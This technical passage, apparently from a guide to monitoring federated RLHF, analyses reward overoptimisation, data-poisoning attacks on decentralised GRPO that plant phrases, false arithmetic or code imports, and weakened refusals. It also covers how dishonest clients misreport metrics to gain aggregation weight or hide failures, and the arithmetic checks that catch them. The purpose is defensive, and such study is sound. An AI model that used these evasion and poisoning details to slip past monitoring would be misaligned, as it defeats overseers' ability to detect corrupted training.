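Their argument splits the proxy reward U into true utility V and an error X, so U = V + X. The argument depends on how often the reference model's answers earn extreme rewards. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, is one in which the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises.

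Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the average reward rises by about 1.5, while the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.013 nats. Giving answers that score above a million, one time in a million, produces the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that by going further into the tail, a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If utility has light tails, such a small divergence can't raise it much above the reference model's level.

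The trick fails when the scores have light tails. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t), making one in 1,000 answers score above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat, and going further into the tail would not reduce it.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On text written by a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. They then searched for inputs that this model overrated and found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised KL by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

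Light tails alone don't guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility can grow without limit under a weakening KL penalty if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, but they accept that independence probably fails in practice. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but affect only middling answers. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers whose scores were inflated by error, and as selection keeps getting stricter, average quality falls back to where it began. They suspect that a similar dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

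*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post with an earlier version of the argument, called it potentially impossible to recognise the problem from the model's actions alone. A reader objected that such a model would be easy to catch, because training would have to sample some extreme rewards to learn from them, and those would stand out in the log. The author softened the claim to "difficult" but remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people couldn't inspect.

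Another response is to replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures used in privacy accounting. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting this divergence prevents unbounded reward inflation under certain conditions. In the example with scores above 1,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9, while the KL is 0.013, because Rényi divergence gives much more weight to large changes in probability. But the proof requires tails that fall faster than a power law, so its guarantee wouldn't cover that example.

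Bounded rewards prevent the problem. If scores run from 0 to 1, an answer that appears once in 1,000 can raise the average by at most 0.001. Clipping protects a hospital only if it applies to the scores used in training. If the hospital trains on raw scores and clips only the ones it reports, the clipping hides the extreme scores. The reported reward and the KL both stay flat, and a sample of 1,000 drafts has a 37% chance of containing none of the extreme ones. The coordinator should therefore ask what share of training scores hit a limit, because training runs usually produce far more drafts than a monitoring sample.

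### When gaming makes a score ambiguous

Once gamed answers are found, the metric still needs a rule for counting them. Suppose a hospital's scoring program passes 700 of 1,000 drafts, and clinicians find that 100 of those passed only because they contained a phrase the program overrates. The pass rate is 70% if these drafts count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 67% if they are left out. The specification should fix one rule in advance and require hospitals to report the number of gamed drafts separately. Otherwise an honest hospital could change its pass rate by 10 points just by changing how it counts these drafts.

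### Poisoned answers from another client

An honest client can also report accurately on a model that someone else has corrupted. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies this in decentralised GRPO, where participants exchange written answers instead of weight changes. Each participant scores all the answers with the same reward function and trains its own model on them. Hospitals that keep their drafts private wouldn't train this way, but the experiment shows what a reward function can fail to measure.

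The reward checked only the final answer to a mathematics problem or the output of a program, so an attacker could submit a correct solution with extra text in it. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same relative score. If 3 of 12 answers to a prompt are correct and all 3 come from the attacker, each of those answers gets a relative score of +1.73, and training reinforces the extra text along with the solution.

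In the main experiments, one participant in four was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion weights. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks.

| Attack | Effect on honest models | Honest models' training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the phrase "All hail to the thief" | In almost all answers within about 40 iterations | Slightly lower |
| Teach that 2 + 2 = 5 | Success rate of about 90% | No drop reported |
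| Make answers needlessly long | Length more than doubled | No drop reported |
| Import the attacker's code library | Success rate above 50% | Clearly lower |

Only the code attack clearly reduced the reward. In the phrase attack, almost every answer contained the attacker's text, but the reward barely changed. In both attacks that lowered the reward, honest and malicious participants answered the same prompts. This may have contributed to the drop, though Blagoev and colleagues say they have no strong evidence for it.

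The false sum lowered accuracy on held-out questions that naturally call for adding or multiplying 2 and 2. Averaging over all questions dilutes this loss. If these questions make up 2% of the test and accuracy on them falls from 70% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by 1 percentage point.

KL should detect some of these attacks better than others, although Blagoev and colleagues didn't test it for this purpose. If the reference model would open an answer with the attacker's phrase one time in a billion and the poisoned model always does, the phrase alone adds about 21 nats per answer. The false sum is harder to detect because it adds only 0.23 nats to the average, if the reference model would write "5" there 1% of the time and one answer in 20 contains the sum. The trained model itself writes the long answers, so their mean length is the clearest sign of that attack.

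A metric that detects an attack may not prevent it. Blagoev and colleagues added a KL penalty to training, with β at 0.01 and 0.1, but it gave minimal protection against the phrase and slowed honest learning. They also argue against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because early in training a model learns most from its few unexpectedly good answers, which the filter would wrongly flag.

Using another language model to judge each answer worked better, but the false alarm rate depended on the model and the instructions. Except where noted, the table gives error rates for judges that wrote a critique before deciding. The honest answers were high-quality solutions from the training dataset.

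| Judge | Accepted answers with the phrase | Accepted answers with the false sum | Rejected honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 38% | 7.4% | 16.8% |
| 14 billion weights | 3.75% | 1.54% | 25.25% |
| 14 billion weights, decision only | 86% | 19.44% | 5% |
| 32 billion weights | 37% | 1.23% | 4% |

The judge that caught the most phrases also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. In training, the 14-billion-parameter judge stopped the phrase and code attacks. The false sum spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. The judge never stopped the long answers, which were correct and contained nothing suspicious. A limit on length would be a simpler defence, though some tasks need long answers.

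### Weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when nobody intends it. A hospital's training data may consist entirely of helpful replies to reasonable questions, with no examples of refusals. Whether the other metrics would reveal the change depends mainly on how many harmful requests they cover.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's messages ask for help with self-harm. The shared model used to refuse 95% of these and now refuses 40%, while it still refuses 2% of all other messages. The overall refusal rate falls from 2.9% to 2.4%. With 1,000 messages in each round, the difference has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the coordinator would probably attribute the drop to chance.

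KL also barely changes. On a self-harm message, the change in the model's decision to refuse adds 1.1 nats. Only one message in 100 is about self-harm, so the average over all messages is 0.011 nats, which is negligible if ordinary training has already produced 10 nats per draft. Differences in what the model writes after agreeing to help would add to this, but only on those same messages.

The loss may even improve. If the validation set contains only helpful replies and the model used to open 5% of its answers to the same messages with a refusal, removing those refusals lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats per reply. A reward for helpfulness could rise for the same reason. The coordinator would then see small improvements in two metrics and no clear change in the others.

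Federated tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. Spadea and Seneviratne tuned Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in 21 ways, combining three training set-ups with seven methods of merging the clients' updates. The original model scored 9.62 out of 100 on AdvBench's harmful requests, where higher scores are safer. Twenty of the tuned models scored higher and one scored lower, at 8.65, but none exceeded 17.5, so all of them remained unsafe by this test. Because the original model refused so little, tuning had little room to make it worse, so the experiment is limited evidence about a well-protected hospital assistant.

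In one of their training set-ups, helpfulness did not reliably predict safety. The model with the highest safety score, 17.50, had the second-lowest conversation score, 7.83 out of 10. The model with the lowest safety score, 11.92, had the second-highest conversation score, 8.78. Another model did well on both, with 17.12 and 9.03. A coordinator that received only the conversation scores could not have told which models refused more harmful requests.

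Reporting refusal rates by category would reveal the fall from 95% to 40% if the hospital had enough messages about self-harm. But only 1% of its messages are about self-harm, so it would need 40,000 messages to find 400 of them. The coordinator can instead use its own probe prompts if it has the model or the hospital agrees to run them.

### Failures and the movements to expect

The table compares each failure with healthy RLHF training, assuming clients report honestly and privacy noise is negligible. The reward changes for overoptimisation and the four attacks follow experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Blagoev and colleagues. The formatting row draws on Wang and colleagues' training curves. The remaining entries are derived from the definitions and worked examples, and none of these studies measured all four metrics together.

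| Failure | Reward | KL from the reference model | Validation loss | Refusal rate | Trace in the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: healthy training | Up | Up | No fixed direction | Steady | Not applicable |
| Training overoptimises the reward | Up | Up | No fixed direction | Steady, unless the reward affects refusals | **No trace**: same pattern as healthy training |
| Formatting improves but correctness doesn't | Up | Up | No fixed direction | Steady | **No trace** unless clients report reward components |
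| Rare answers earn extreme rewards | Flat if reports are clipped | Almost no change | Almost no change | Steady | **No trace** if reports are clipped |
| Model inserts an attacker's phrase | Slightly down | Well up | Slightly up | Steady | KL |
| Model learns a false sum | Down on affected questions; little change overall | Slightly up | Almost no change | Steady | **No trace** unless results are split by question type |
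| Answers become needlessly long | Little change | Up per draft; may be steady per token | No fixed direction | Steady | Mean length and KL per draft |
| Model imports an attacker's code | Clearly down | Up | No fixed direction | Steady | Reward, but not the cause |
| Model stops refusing rare harmful requests | Flat or up | Almost no change | Flat or slightly down | Down in one category; little change overall | **No trace** unless that category has enough prompts |

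## How clients misreport and what a false report achieves

By misreporting its metrics, a client can hide failures or invent an improvement. The effect depends on how the coordinator uses those metrics. A false reward shown only on a chart misleads whoever reads the chart, but it has a far greater effect if the coordinator uses it to decide how much each client's training counts.

### Motives and honest mistakes

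Clients have a reason to misreport whenever a report determines something they care about. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, give the example of a company that plants fake respondents in a rival's market survey to make the rival misjudge its customers' incomes. Hospitals could have other motives. The cases here are hypothetical.

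Hospital A thinks the shared model neglects its elderly patients, so it overstates its reward to win more weight. Hospital B gets a bonus of €10,000 for every 0.01 of reward gain and reports 0.09 instead of 0.06, which earns it an extra €30,000. Hospital C broke the rules by training on messages from patients who had declined consent. This changed its model's refusal rate, so it keeps reporting the old 5%. Hospital D is short of computing time, so it scores 100 messages and claims to have scored 1,000. Its average is still unbiased, but the standard error is 0.03, about three times what the coordinator assumes.

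A and B send numbers that are too high, while C sends an ordinary one. A check for unusual values might catch A or B, but C chose its number to pass such a check.

Honest mistakes can look as bad as deliberate misreports. If hospital E reports its KL divergence in bits instead of nats, a value of 10 becomes 14.4. If its server still holds the previous round's model, its metrics lag one round behind everyone else's. These faults often leave a pattern, such as a constant factor or a repeated value. They can also look like collusion, as when three hospitals install the same faulty scoring program and their rewards jump together. The pooled number is equally wrong whatever the cause, but an honest hospital can usually rerun the computation and explain the difference.

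### Reports that set aggregation weights

In the design of Chen and colleagues, the coordinator keeps a moving baseline of each client's reported rewards and turns every new report into a score and a weight:

score = (reported reward − baseline) / volatility

weight = exp(score / temperature) / total of exp(score / temperature) over all clients

The volatility is a running estimate of how much the client's reports jump, and the experiments kept it between 0.05 and 0.2. The temperature controls how much more weight higher scores receive. The published experiments on this design, and on the similar one by Guo and colleagues, assume honest clients, so the effects of lying given here are derived from the formulas, not measured in training.

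When ten clients have equal scores, each has a weight of 10%. If one client with a baseline of 0.5 and a volatility of 0.2 falsely reports a reward of 0.9, its score is 2. If the other nine clients have scores of 0.5, the false reporter's weight depends heavily on the temperature.

| Temperature | Weight of the dishonest client |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 23% |
| 2.5 | 17% |

Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature from 2.5 towards 1.5 during training, and the lowest limit they tried was 1.0. Reaching 69% would require a lower temperature than any they tested. Because the temperature falls over time, the same false report gains a client more weight later in training.

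A client that keeps reporting the same false value soon stops benefiting, because the baseline moves toward that value. In the main experiments, the baseline moved 80% of the way in one round, which here would raise it from 0.50 to 0.82. If the client reports 0.9 again, it appears to have gained only 0.08. With the volatility still near 0.2, its score drops to about 0.4, and its weight, at a temperature of 1.5, drops to about 9%, slightly less than an equal share.

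A client can get around the baseline by alternating its reports between 1 and 0. The baseline then swings between 0.83 and 0.17, and each report of 1 looks like a gain of 0.83. At a temperature of 1.5, with nine honest clients whose rewards are flat, the client gets 64% of the weight in one round and 0.7% in the next. Its average is 32%, more than three times an equal share, and it can save a harmful update for the rounds when its weight is high. Two colluding clients that alternate in opposite rounds would hold about 67% between them in every round.

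Anyone who plotted these reports would notice the swings. Smaller swings are harder to notice but achieve little, because the volatility estimate adjusts to them. For example, a client that alternates between reporting 0.5 and 0.7 gets an average weight of 11.6%.

Neither the baseline nor the volatility estimate stops impossible values. The convergence proof assumes that scores are bounded, but the algorithm as written doesn't bound them. A client that reported a reward of 100 would get a score of almost 500 and practically all the weight. The coordinator should at least reject rewards outside the agreed range. It could also cap scores at 2 in either direction, which would cut the alternating client's average weight from 32% to 16%, but would also reduce the weight of an honest client whose reward had risen sharply.

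Guo and colleagues' rule weights clients in proportion to their reported standard deviations and has no baseline. If the true values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the first client has a weight of 10%. If it reports 0.5, its weight rises to 36%, and it can repeat the false report every round. Rewards in these experiments are 0 or 1, so a true standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, and a coordinator that enforced this limit would limit the client's weight to about 36%. Without the limit, the client could report 10 and get a weight of 92%.

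The reported standard deviation also determines how much of its update each client may send when bandwidth is scarce. With an average allowance of half the changed weights and an adaptation strength of 1, the false report of 0.5 raises the first client's allowance from 33% to 72% and cuts the second client's from 50% to 42%. The dishonest client therefore sends more of its update, in addition to getting more weight.

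A false mean reward achieves less in this design. Clients use the broadcast average and the spread of the clients' means only to adjust how much they emphasise each prompt, and the emphasis always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. With true means of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, clients give 2.4 times as much emphasis to a prompt the model solves 25% of the time as to one it solves 75% of the time. If the last client reports 100 instead of 0.4, the two prompts get almost equal emphasis. This effectively disables the feature, but it doesn't let the client control which prompts get more emphasis. The feature added about 1 percentage point to average accuracy in Guo and colleagues' tests.

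A client can gain undeserved weight even with a truthful report. It could pick prompts that the model gets right half the time, or replace its scoring program with a coin toss. The model learns nothing from random scores of 0 and 1, but their standard deviation is 0.5, which the formula counts as the strongest possible learning signal.

A learned weighting rule may have the same weakness. In *FedMHAR*, Dey, Sen and Mallick (2026) train a program on the server to assign trust weights to clients with wearable sensors, based on each client's validation signals. If the clients compute those signals themselves, a false signal could change a client's weight. It could also change the client's learning rate, because clients adjust their training to the weights they receive.

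Fixing the weights in advance is the safest option, and published results suggest that it lowers accuracy only slightly. Guo and colleagues' model averaged 36.39% on five mathematics benchmarks with equal weights and 38.01% with weights based on reported standard deviations. Compared with weighting by data volume, Chen and colleagues' reward-based weights raised accuracy from 40.66% to 41.86% on one benchmark, a gain about as large as the standard deviation of the results, and from 38.66% to 40.76% on another. But clients also report their own data volume, so weights must be equal or set by contract to keep reports from changing them.

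### What one client can do to a total

Most metrics don't set weights, and the coordinator may see only the total of the clients' values. In the earlier example of 1,000 phones, a faulty training round lowered the mean refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.85, which lowered the total by 50. If the coordinator adds up whatever it receives, a single phone can cancel that drop by reporting 50.85 instead of 0.85.

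Secure aggregation hides the impossible value, and its wrap-around arithmetic even lets a client report a negative count. In the three-hospital example, where totals wrap around at 1,000, hospital B could enter 995 instead of 35. This has the same effect as entering −5, so the total would drop from 67 to 27, which is fewer than the 32 refusals the other two hospitals counted honestly.

A range check limits how much a false report can change the total. If every phone's rate has to lie between 0 and 1, a phone that misreports can add at most 0.15 to the total, and hiding the five-point fall takes 334 such phones instead of one. When the coordinator can't see individual reports, it needs a cryptographic range proof to enforce the limit.

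### How local noise amplifies a lie

Local noise makes range checks much weaker. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, an honest phone whose true rate is 0.85 sends a value above 5 about eight times in 1,000, so the coordinator can't treat a 5 as proof of cheating. About 12 dishonest phones that each send 5 would hide the fall.

The effect is easiest to calculate for randomized response, a method for yes-or-no questions. Each phone tests one prompt and records 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. The phone sends the true value with probability p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite value with probability q = 1 − p. The coordinator corrects for the random answers with

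estimated refusal rate = (share of ones received − q) / (p − q)

Dividing by p − q corrects the average, but it also makes each message count for more than one phone. In the table, 1% of phones have a true value of 0 but skip the randomization and send 1.

| ε | Chance of a true answer | What a received 1 counts as | What a received 0 counts as | Shift in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
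| 3 | 95.3% | 1.05 refusals | −0.05 refusals | 1.05 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.58 refusals | −0.58 refusals | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 refusals | −9.5 refusals | 10.5 points |

In a range-checked sum without local noise, the same phones could shift the rate by only 1 point. Every message in the table is a valid 0 or 1, so a range check would reject none of them.

A cleverer protocol can't remove the problem. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved a lower bound for every non-interactive protocol, meaning one in which clients send their reports without a back-and-forth exchange. If m of n clients are dishonest, the error in an estimated share is at least of the order of

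1/(ε√n) + m/(εn)

The first term comes from privacy noise and the second from manipulation. Clients that lied about their data but randomized the false values correctly would add an error of m/n. Strong privacy makes an honest message almost independent of the client's data, so the coordinator has to magnify tiny differences between messages, which also magnifies the effect of false messages.

Ignoring constant factors, manipulation and noise can add equal error when the number of dishonest phones, m, is the square root of the total number, n. So 100 dishonest phones among 10,000 can add as much error as the noise, and so can 1,000 among a million. Recruiting more phones reduces the noise but doesn't help against manipulation if the dishonest share stays the same.

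The shift is easy to detect in a large population. With a million phones, ε = 1 and a true refusal rate of 5%, the table's 1.6-point shift is about 16 standard errors. But the proof constructs cases in which the protocol cannot distinguish a manipulated set of reports from an honest set with a higher true rate, so the coordinator would need other evidence to tell whether the model or the phones had changed.

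Detailed breakdowns add to the risk, because dishonest clients can distort a distribution over d categories about √d times more than a single yes-or-no share, as Cheu and colleagues found. At ε = 1 with 100 categories, roughly 10% of clients could make the distribution meaningless, again ignoring constants.

How much fake clients can distort an estimate also depends on the randomization scheme, even when the privacy guarantee is the same. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, list formulas from earlier work on clients that try to inflate one category. As an example, each phone might report which of 20 categories its latest refusal belonged to, at ε = 1, with one category's true share at 5%. By these formulas, if 1% of the phones are fake, they can raise that category's estimated share by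 12 percentage points when each phone sends a single randomized category, and by 3.1 points when each phone sends 20 separate yes-or-no values with optimized noise.

### Steering a mean and variance to chosen values

A client that wants to hide a decline needs to move the metric to a believable value, rather than push it as far as possible. Li and colleagues tested this on New York taxi mileage, American incomes and the pay of retired city employees in San Francisco. Every user reported under local noise, and the server estimated the mean and variance together. Fake users made up about 10% of the population by default.

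The attackers first estimated the number of real users and the totals of their values and squared values. In practice they could take these from published statistics, but in the experiments they used a sample of 1,000 users. They then calculated which fake messages would bring both estimates to the chosen targets, and sent those messages without randomizing them.

On the taxi data, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the true mean was −0.022 and the true variance was 0.34. The attackers aimed for 0.06 and 0.33. Even when they misjudged the total of the real values by 18%, the server's estimates were 0.056 and 0.329. Li and colleagues also tried fake users who lied about their data but added the noise correctly. Those users missed the targets by more, and some targets were out of reach even when 10% of all users were fake.

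Of the two noise schemes tested, the piecewise mechanism let attackers reach a wider range of targets. At ε = 1, a message counts as at most 4.08 under the piecewise mechanism and 2.16 under stochastic rounding, although no true value exceeds 1. The piecewise mechanism also adds less noise when ε is large, so a coordinator that chooses a scheme only for its accuracy may make manipulation easier.

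Li and colleagues found that a larger ε helps the attacker, whereas the lower bound implies that a smaller one does. Both can be true because the attacks have different goals. Each false message shifts the estimate further when ε is small, which helps an attacker who wants to distort it as much as possible. An attacker aiming for a specific value benefits from a large ε, because honest users add less noise and the final estimate is easier to predict. Even at ε = 0.1, the attack on the retirement data came within 2.2% of the target mean and 4% of the target variance. Changing ε therefore can't protect a coordinator against both kinds of attack.

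The attack depends on knowing roughly what honest clients report. Guo and colleagues' coordinator broadcasts reward statistics each round, which would make it much easier for a dishonest client to choose a believable number.

### Fake and colluding clients

Li and colleagues assume that attackers can buy accounts cheaply. In a public service, fake clients are dangerous even when their metrics look normal, because each one also adds an update to the shared model. If five fake clients join five honest ones, equal weights give the fakes half the total. Under the standard-deviation rule, the fakes would get 71% if each reported 0.5 and the honest clients reported the true values from the earlier example, which add up to 1.0.

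Equal weights protect against false metrics but not false identities, so the coordinator still needs contracts or other limits on who can join.

Contracts don't prevent real clients from colluding. Three of the five hospitals might belong to the same chain and agree to report a reward gain of 0.15 when the true gains are near zero. The two honest hospitals would then look like the outliers, and any method that uses the majority to identify honest clients would classify the chain's hospitals as honest.

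### Clipping and medians

A coordinator can replace the ordinary mean with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme reports. The table compares three options for the hospitals' reward gains. The true gains are 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.18. Each dishonest hospital reports 1.00 instead, starting with the hospitals that have the lowest gains.

| Dishonest hospitals | Mean | Mean after clipping to ±0.20 | Median |
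|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.156 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.178 | 1.00 |

The median stays within the range of honest values until dishonest hospitals form a majority, and then it fails completely. The clipped mean has no such threshold, because each report can move it only by a limited amount. With two dishonest hospitals, the clipped mean is closer to the truth than the median. Clipping before taking the median would limit the last value to 0.20.

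Both methods treat an honest hospital with unusual results like a dishonest one. Suppose all five hospitals report truthfully, but the new model works badly for the first hospital's patients, so that hospital's gain is −0.30 instead of 0.06. The mean falls from 0.102 to 0.030, but the clipped mean falls only to 0.050, and the median stays at 0.09. A coordinator that watched the median would see no change, even though one hospital's patients were getting much worse replies.

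Discarding outliers can cause lasting harm to a minority of clients. In the eight-language experiment by Sant and colleagues, dropping the two highest losses each round would have repeatedly excluded clients whose languages were rare. If the coordinator also dropped their updates, the model would stop learning from them. Comparing each client with its own past reduces this harm, but it requires individual reports and, as the alternating client showed, still allows a different kind of false report.

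Li and colleagues propose a defence for noisy reports that also relies on an honest majority. The server draws many random subsets of users, estimates the mean for each and sorts the estimates into two clusters. It keeps the cluster with more subsets and discards the other. Smaller subsets are more likely to contain no fake users, but their estimates are noisier. If 10% of users are fake, a subset of 5 has a 59% chance of containing none, while a subset of 50 has only a 0.5% chance. At ε = 1, however, the noise in an estimate from five reports is almost half the range of values. The discarded cluster could also include genuine users whose values differ from the majority's.

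### Making clients randomize correctly

Verifiable randomization addresses the amplification itself. The protocol by Kato and colleagues imitates a trusted intermediary that takes the client's value, applies the agreed noise and gives the server only the noisy value, which the client never sees. A client therefore can't choose a convenient noisy value and claim it was random.

In the earlier example with 20 categories, this would reduce the effect of the fake phones from 12 points to just under 1 point. The phones could still report the wrong category for their refusals, but each false report would count only once. The protocol doesn't need to detect a particular attack and, unlike medians and outlier filters, it doesn't penalise unusual honest values.

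Its main drawback is that every client has to do extra computation and communication. Kato and colleagues call the overhead acceptable for the three schemes they tested. Still, a phone with an old processor or a poor connection is more likely to drop out before it finishes. If such phones are common in one region or income group, the metric will include less data from the people who use them.

Cheu and colleagues recommend either enforcing correct randomization, for example through software attestation, or using cryptographic methods that match the accuracy of adding noise centrally. If the second approach includes a range check on each report, 1% of clients can shift a refusal rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

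## Checking reported reward, KL divergence and loss against one another

If a hospital reports a reward gain of 0.20 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per draft, the coordinator can reject the pair without reading any drafts, because no model can gain that much reward with so little divergence. Several such relations between the metrics can be checked with arithmetic alone. Each check makes assumptions about how the client trains and measures, so an honest client can fail if it doesn't meet them.

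### The least drift that a gain requires

The average of a reward between 0 and 1 rises only if the model moves probability from low-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones. The gain therefore can't exceed the total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. So

gain ≤ √(KL / 2), or equivalently KL ≥ 2 × gain²

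*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the limit on the gain for any bounded reward as √(2M² × KL), where M is the largest absolute reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from each leaves the gain unchanged and makes M equal to 0.5, which gives the formula above. A gain of 0.20 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 0.08 nats. The check is valid only if the KL divergence covers whole drafts and both metrics use the same prompts.

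This check is of little use for heavily trained models. The limit on the gain reaches 1, the full reward scale, at 2 nats, so at 10 nats per draft any gain would pass. The check is most useful for catching clients that report KL per token as KL per draft.

A coordinator that knows the reference model's mean reward can use a stricter version. Imagine turning each reward into a coin toss, so that a draft with a reward of 0.7 comes up heads 70% of the time. Tossing coins can't increase the divergence between the two models, so the KL must be at least the divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are the two mean rewards, m₀ for the reference model and m₁ for the trained one:

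KL ≥ m₁ log(m₁/m₀) + (1 − m₁) log((1 − m₁)/(1 − m₀))

Raising the average reward from 0.50 to 0.70 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.082 nats, only slightly more than in the previous example. A rise from 0.05 to 0.25 requires at least 0.225 nats because the reference model rarely earned the reward.

The same reasoning applies to the share of drafts with any given property. If refusals on a fixed set of messages rise from 5% to 40%, the KL on those messages must be at least 0.56 nats. Clients with private reward scales can check their win rates against the reference model. If ties count as half a win, a model identical to the reference would win half the time, so a 60% win rate implies a KL of at least 0.02 nats.

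A hospital could also inflate its average reward without training, by generating 16 drafts for each message and scoring only the best. If it reports that average with the KL of its barely changed model, the pair may fail the check, because the reported KL omits the drift caused by selecting drafts. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that choosing the best of n answers produces a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for 16 drafts, and a win rate of at most n/(n + 1), or 94%. Many researchers had treated this KL bound as the exact value. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, and the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The bound is close to the true KL when each individual answer is very improbable, which is usually the case for long drafts.

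Mroueh points out that most reward models have no upper or lower limit, because their last layer can output any number. For those, the limit depends on how the reference model's rewards are distributed. If they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

|change in mean reward| ≤ σ √(2 × KL)

If σ is 0.1 for every prompt, a KL divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 0.20, whereas the limit for rewards between 0 and 1 would allow any gain at that divergence. But the coordinator can't simply use a reported standard deviation as σ, because a few rare answers with very high rewards could break the limit while barely changing the standard deviation. Mroueh's version for somewhat heavier tails adds a term proportional to the KL divergence.

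### The most drift that a gain can justify

A client that trains with a KL penalty tries to raise reward − β × KL. The reference model has a KL of zero, so if training has left the client's model better than the reference by this measure,

gain ≥ β × KL, or equivalently KL ≤ gain / β

With β at 0.05 and a reward gain of 0.20, the KL divergence must be between 0.08 and 4 nats. If a client reports 10 nats, the implied KL penalty is 0.50, which is more than the reward gain.

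*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the gain equals β times the sum of the KL in both directions. The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-answer example, with rewards of 0 and 1 and β at 1, it gives the good answer 73.1% of the time. The gain is 0.231, the KL is 0.111 and the KL in the other direction is 0.120. The general limit on the gain for a KL of 0.111 is 0.236, so a model can come very close to it.

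Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real training runs using GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, with the optimal curve of reward gain against KL. On both a summarisation task and a safety task, the two methods stayed well below the curve at every KL they reached, whereas best-of-n sampling nearly matched it. A client that claims GRPO training but reports a gain on the curve is worth questioning, though two tasks are too little evidence to justify an alarm. Estimating the curve requires only the reference model's drafts and their scores, usually fewer than 1,000 drafts per prompt. For 20 messages, that is up to 20,000 drafts, which the hospital would have to generate because the messages are private.

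Failing the maximum-KL check is weaker evidence of misreporting than failing the minimum-KL check, because the maximum depends on the assumption that training succeeded, while the minimum follows from the definitions. A hospital whose training went badly could honestly report a KL divergence of 10 nats and a gain of 0.20. The shared model could also fail this check, because averaging five improved models doesn't guarantee an improved one.

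GRPO also changes how much KL divergence a given gain in reward can justify, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If that is 0.3, a β of 0.05 acts roughly like 0.015 on the original scale, and a gain of 0.20 could justify 13.3 nats instead of 4. This conversion is approximate when the standard deviation varies between prompts. Many programs also average the penalty over tokens, which changes the objective when drafts differ in length, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave per-token penalties to future work. When β is zero, the check can detect only a fall in reward.

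### Mean and spread of the rewards

For any number between 0 and 1, the square is no larger than the number itself. The mean of the squared rewards therefore can't exceed the mean reward m, which limits the standard deviation:

standard deviation ≤ √(m(1 − m))

For rewards between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.9, the standard deviation can be at most 0.3, so a reported value of 0.5 is impossible. Programs that divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance can report up to √(n/(n − 1)) times the limit. That is 0.316 for 10 rewards with a mean of 0.9, and 0.577 for four rewards with a mean of 0.5, so a coordinator that rejected everything above 0.5 would reject honest clients.

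If every reward is either 0 or 1, each reward equals its square, so the standard deviation must equal its upper limit. A client with a mean reward of 0.9 over all its drafts must report a standard deviation of 0.3, apart from the correction. Some programs instead log the average standard deviation within groups, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.3.

In the design of Guo and colleagues, a client's reported standard deviation sets its weight, so this check limits the weight a client can claim. In the earlier example, a client raised its weight from 10% to 36% by reporting a standard deviation of 0.5. If the same client reports a mean of 0.9, the check limits its standard deviation to 0.3 and its weight to 25%. The client can get back to 36% by also reporting a mean of 0.5, so the check only forces it to falsify two numbers instead of one.

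The share of prompts whose answers all earn the same reward also limits the average reward spread. If that share is 60%, only 40% of the groups have any spread, so the average over all groups can't exceed 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, before the small-sample correction.

### What the loss should be

Relative scores in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the reward part of the loss cancels out if the client makes one update per batch and gives every answer equal weight, whatever its length. This leaves

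loss = β × estimated KL per token

In the log from *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the loss closely matches β times the KL divergence. The final KL was 0.000551 and β was 0.04, which predicts a loss of 0.0000221. The logged loss was 0.0000217, about 2% lower. A closer match would require computing the KL and the loss from the same completions with the same KL estimator.

Several common training choices break the equation.

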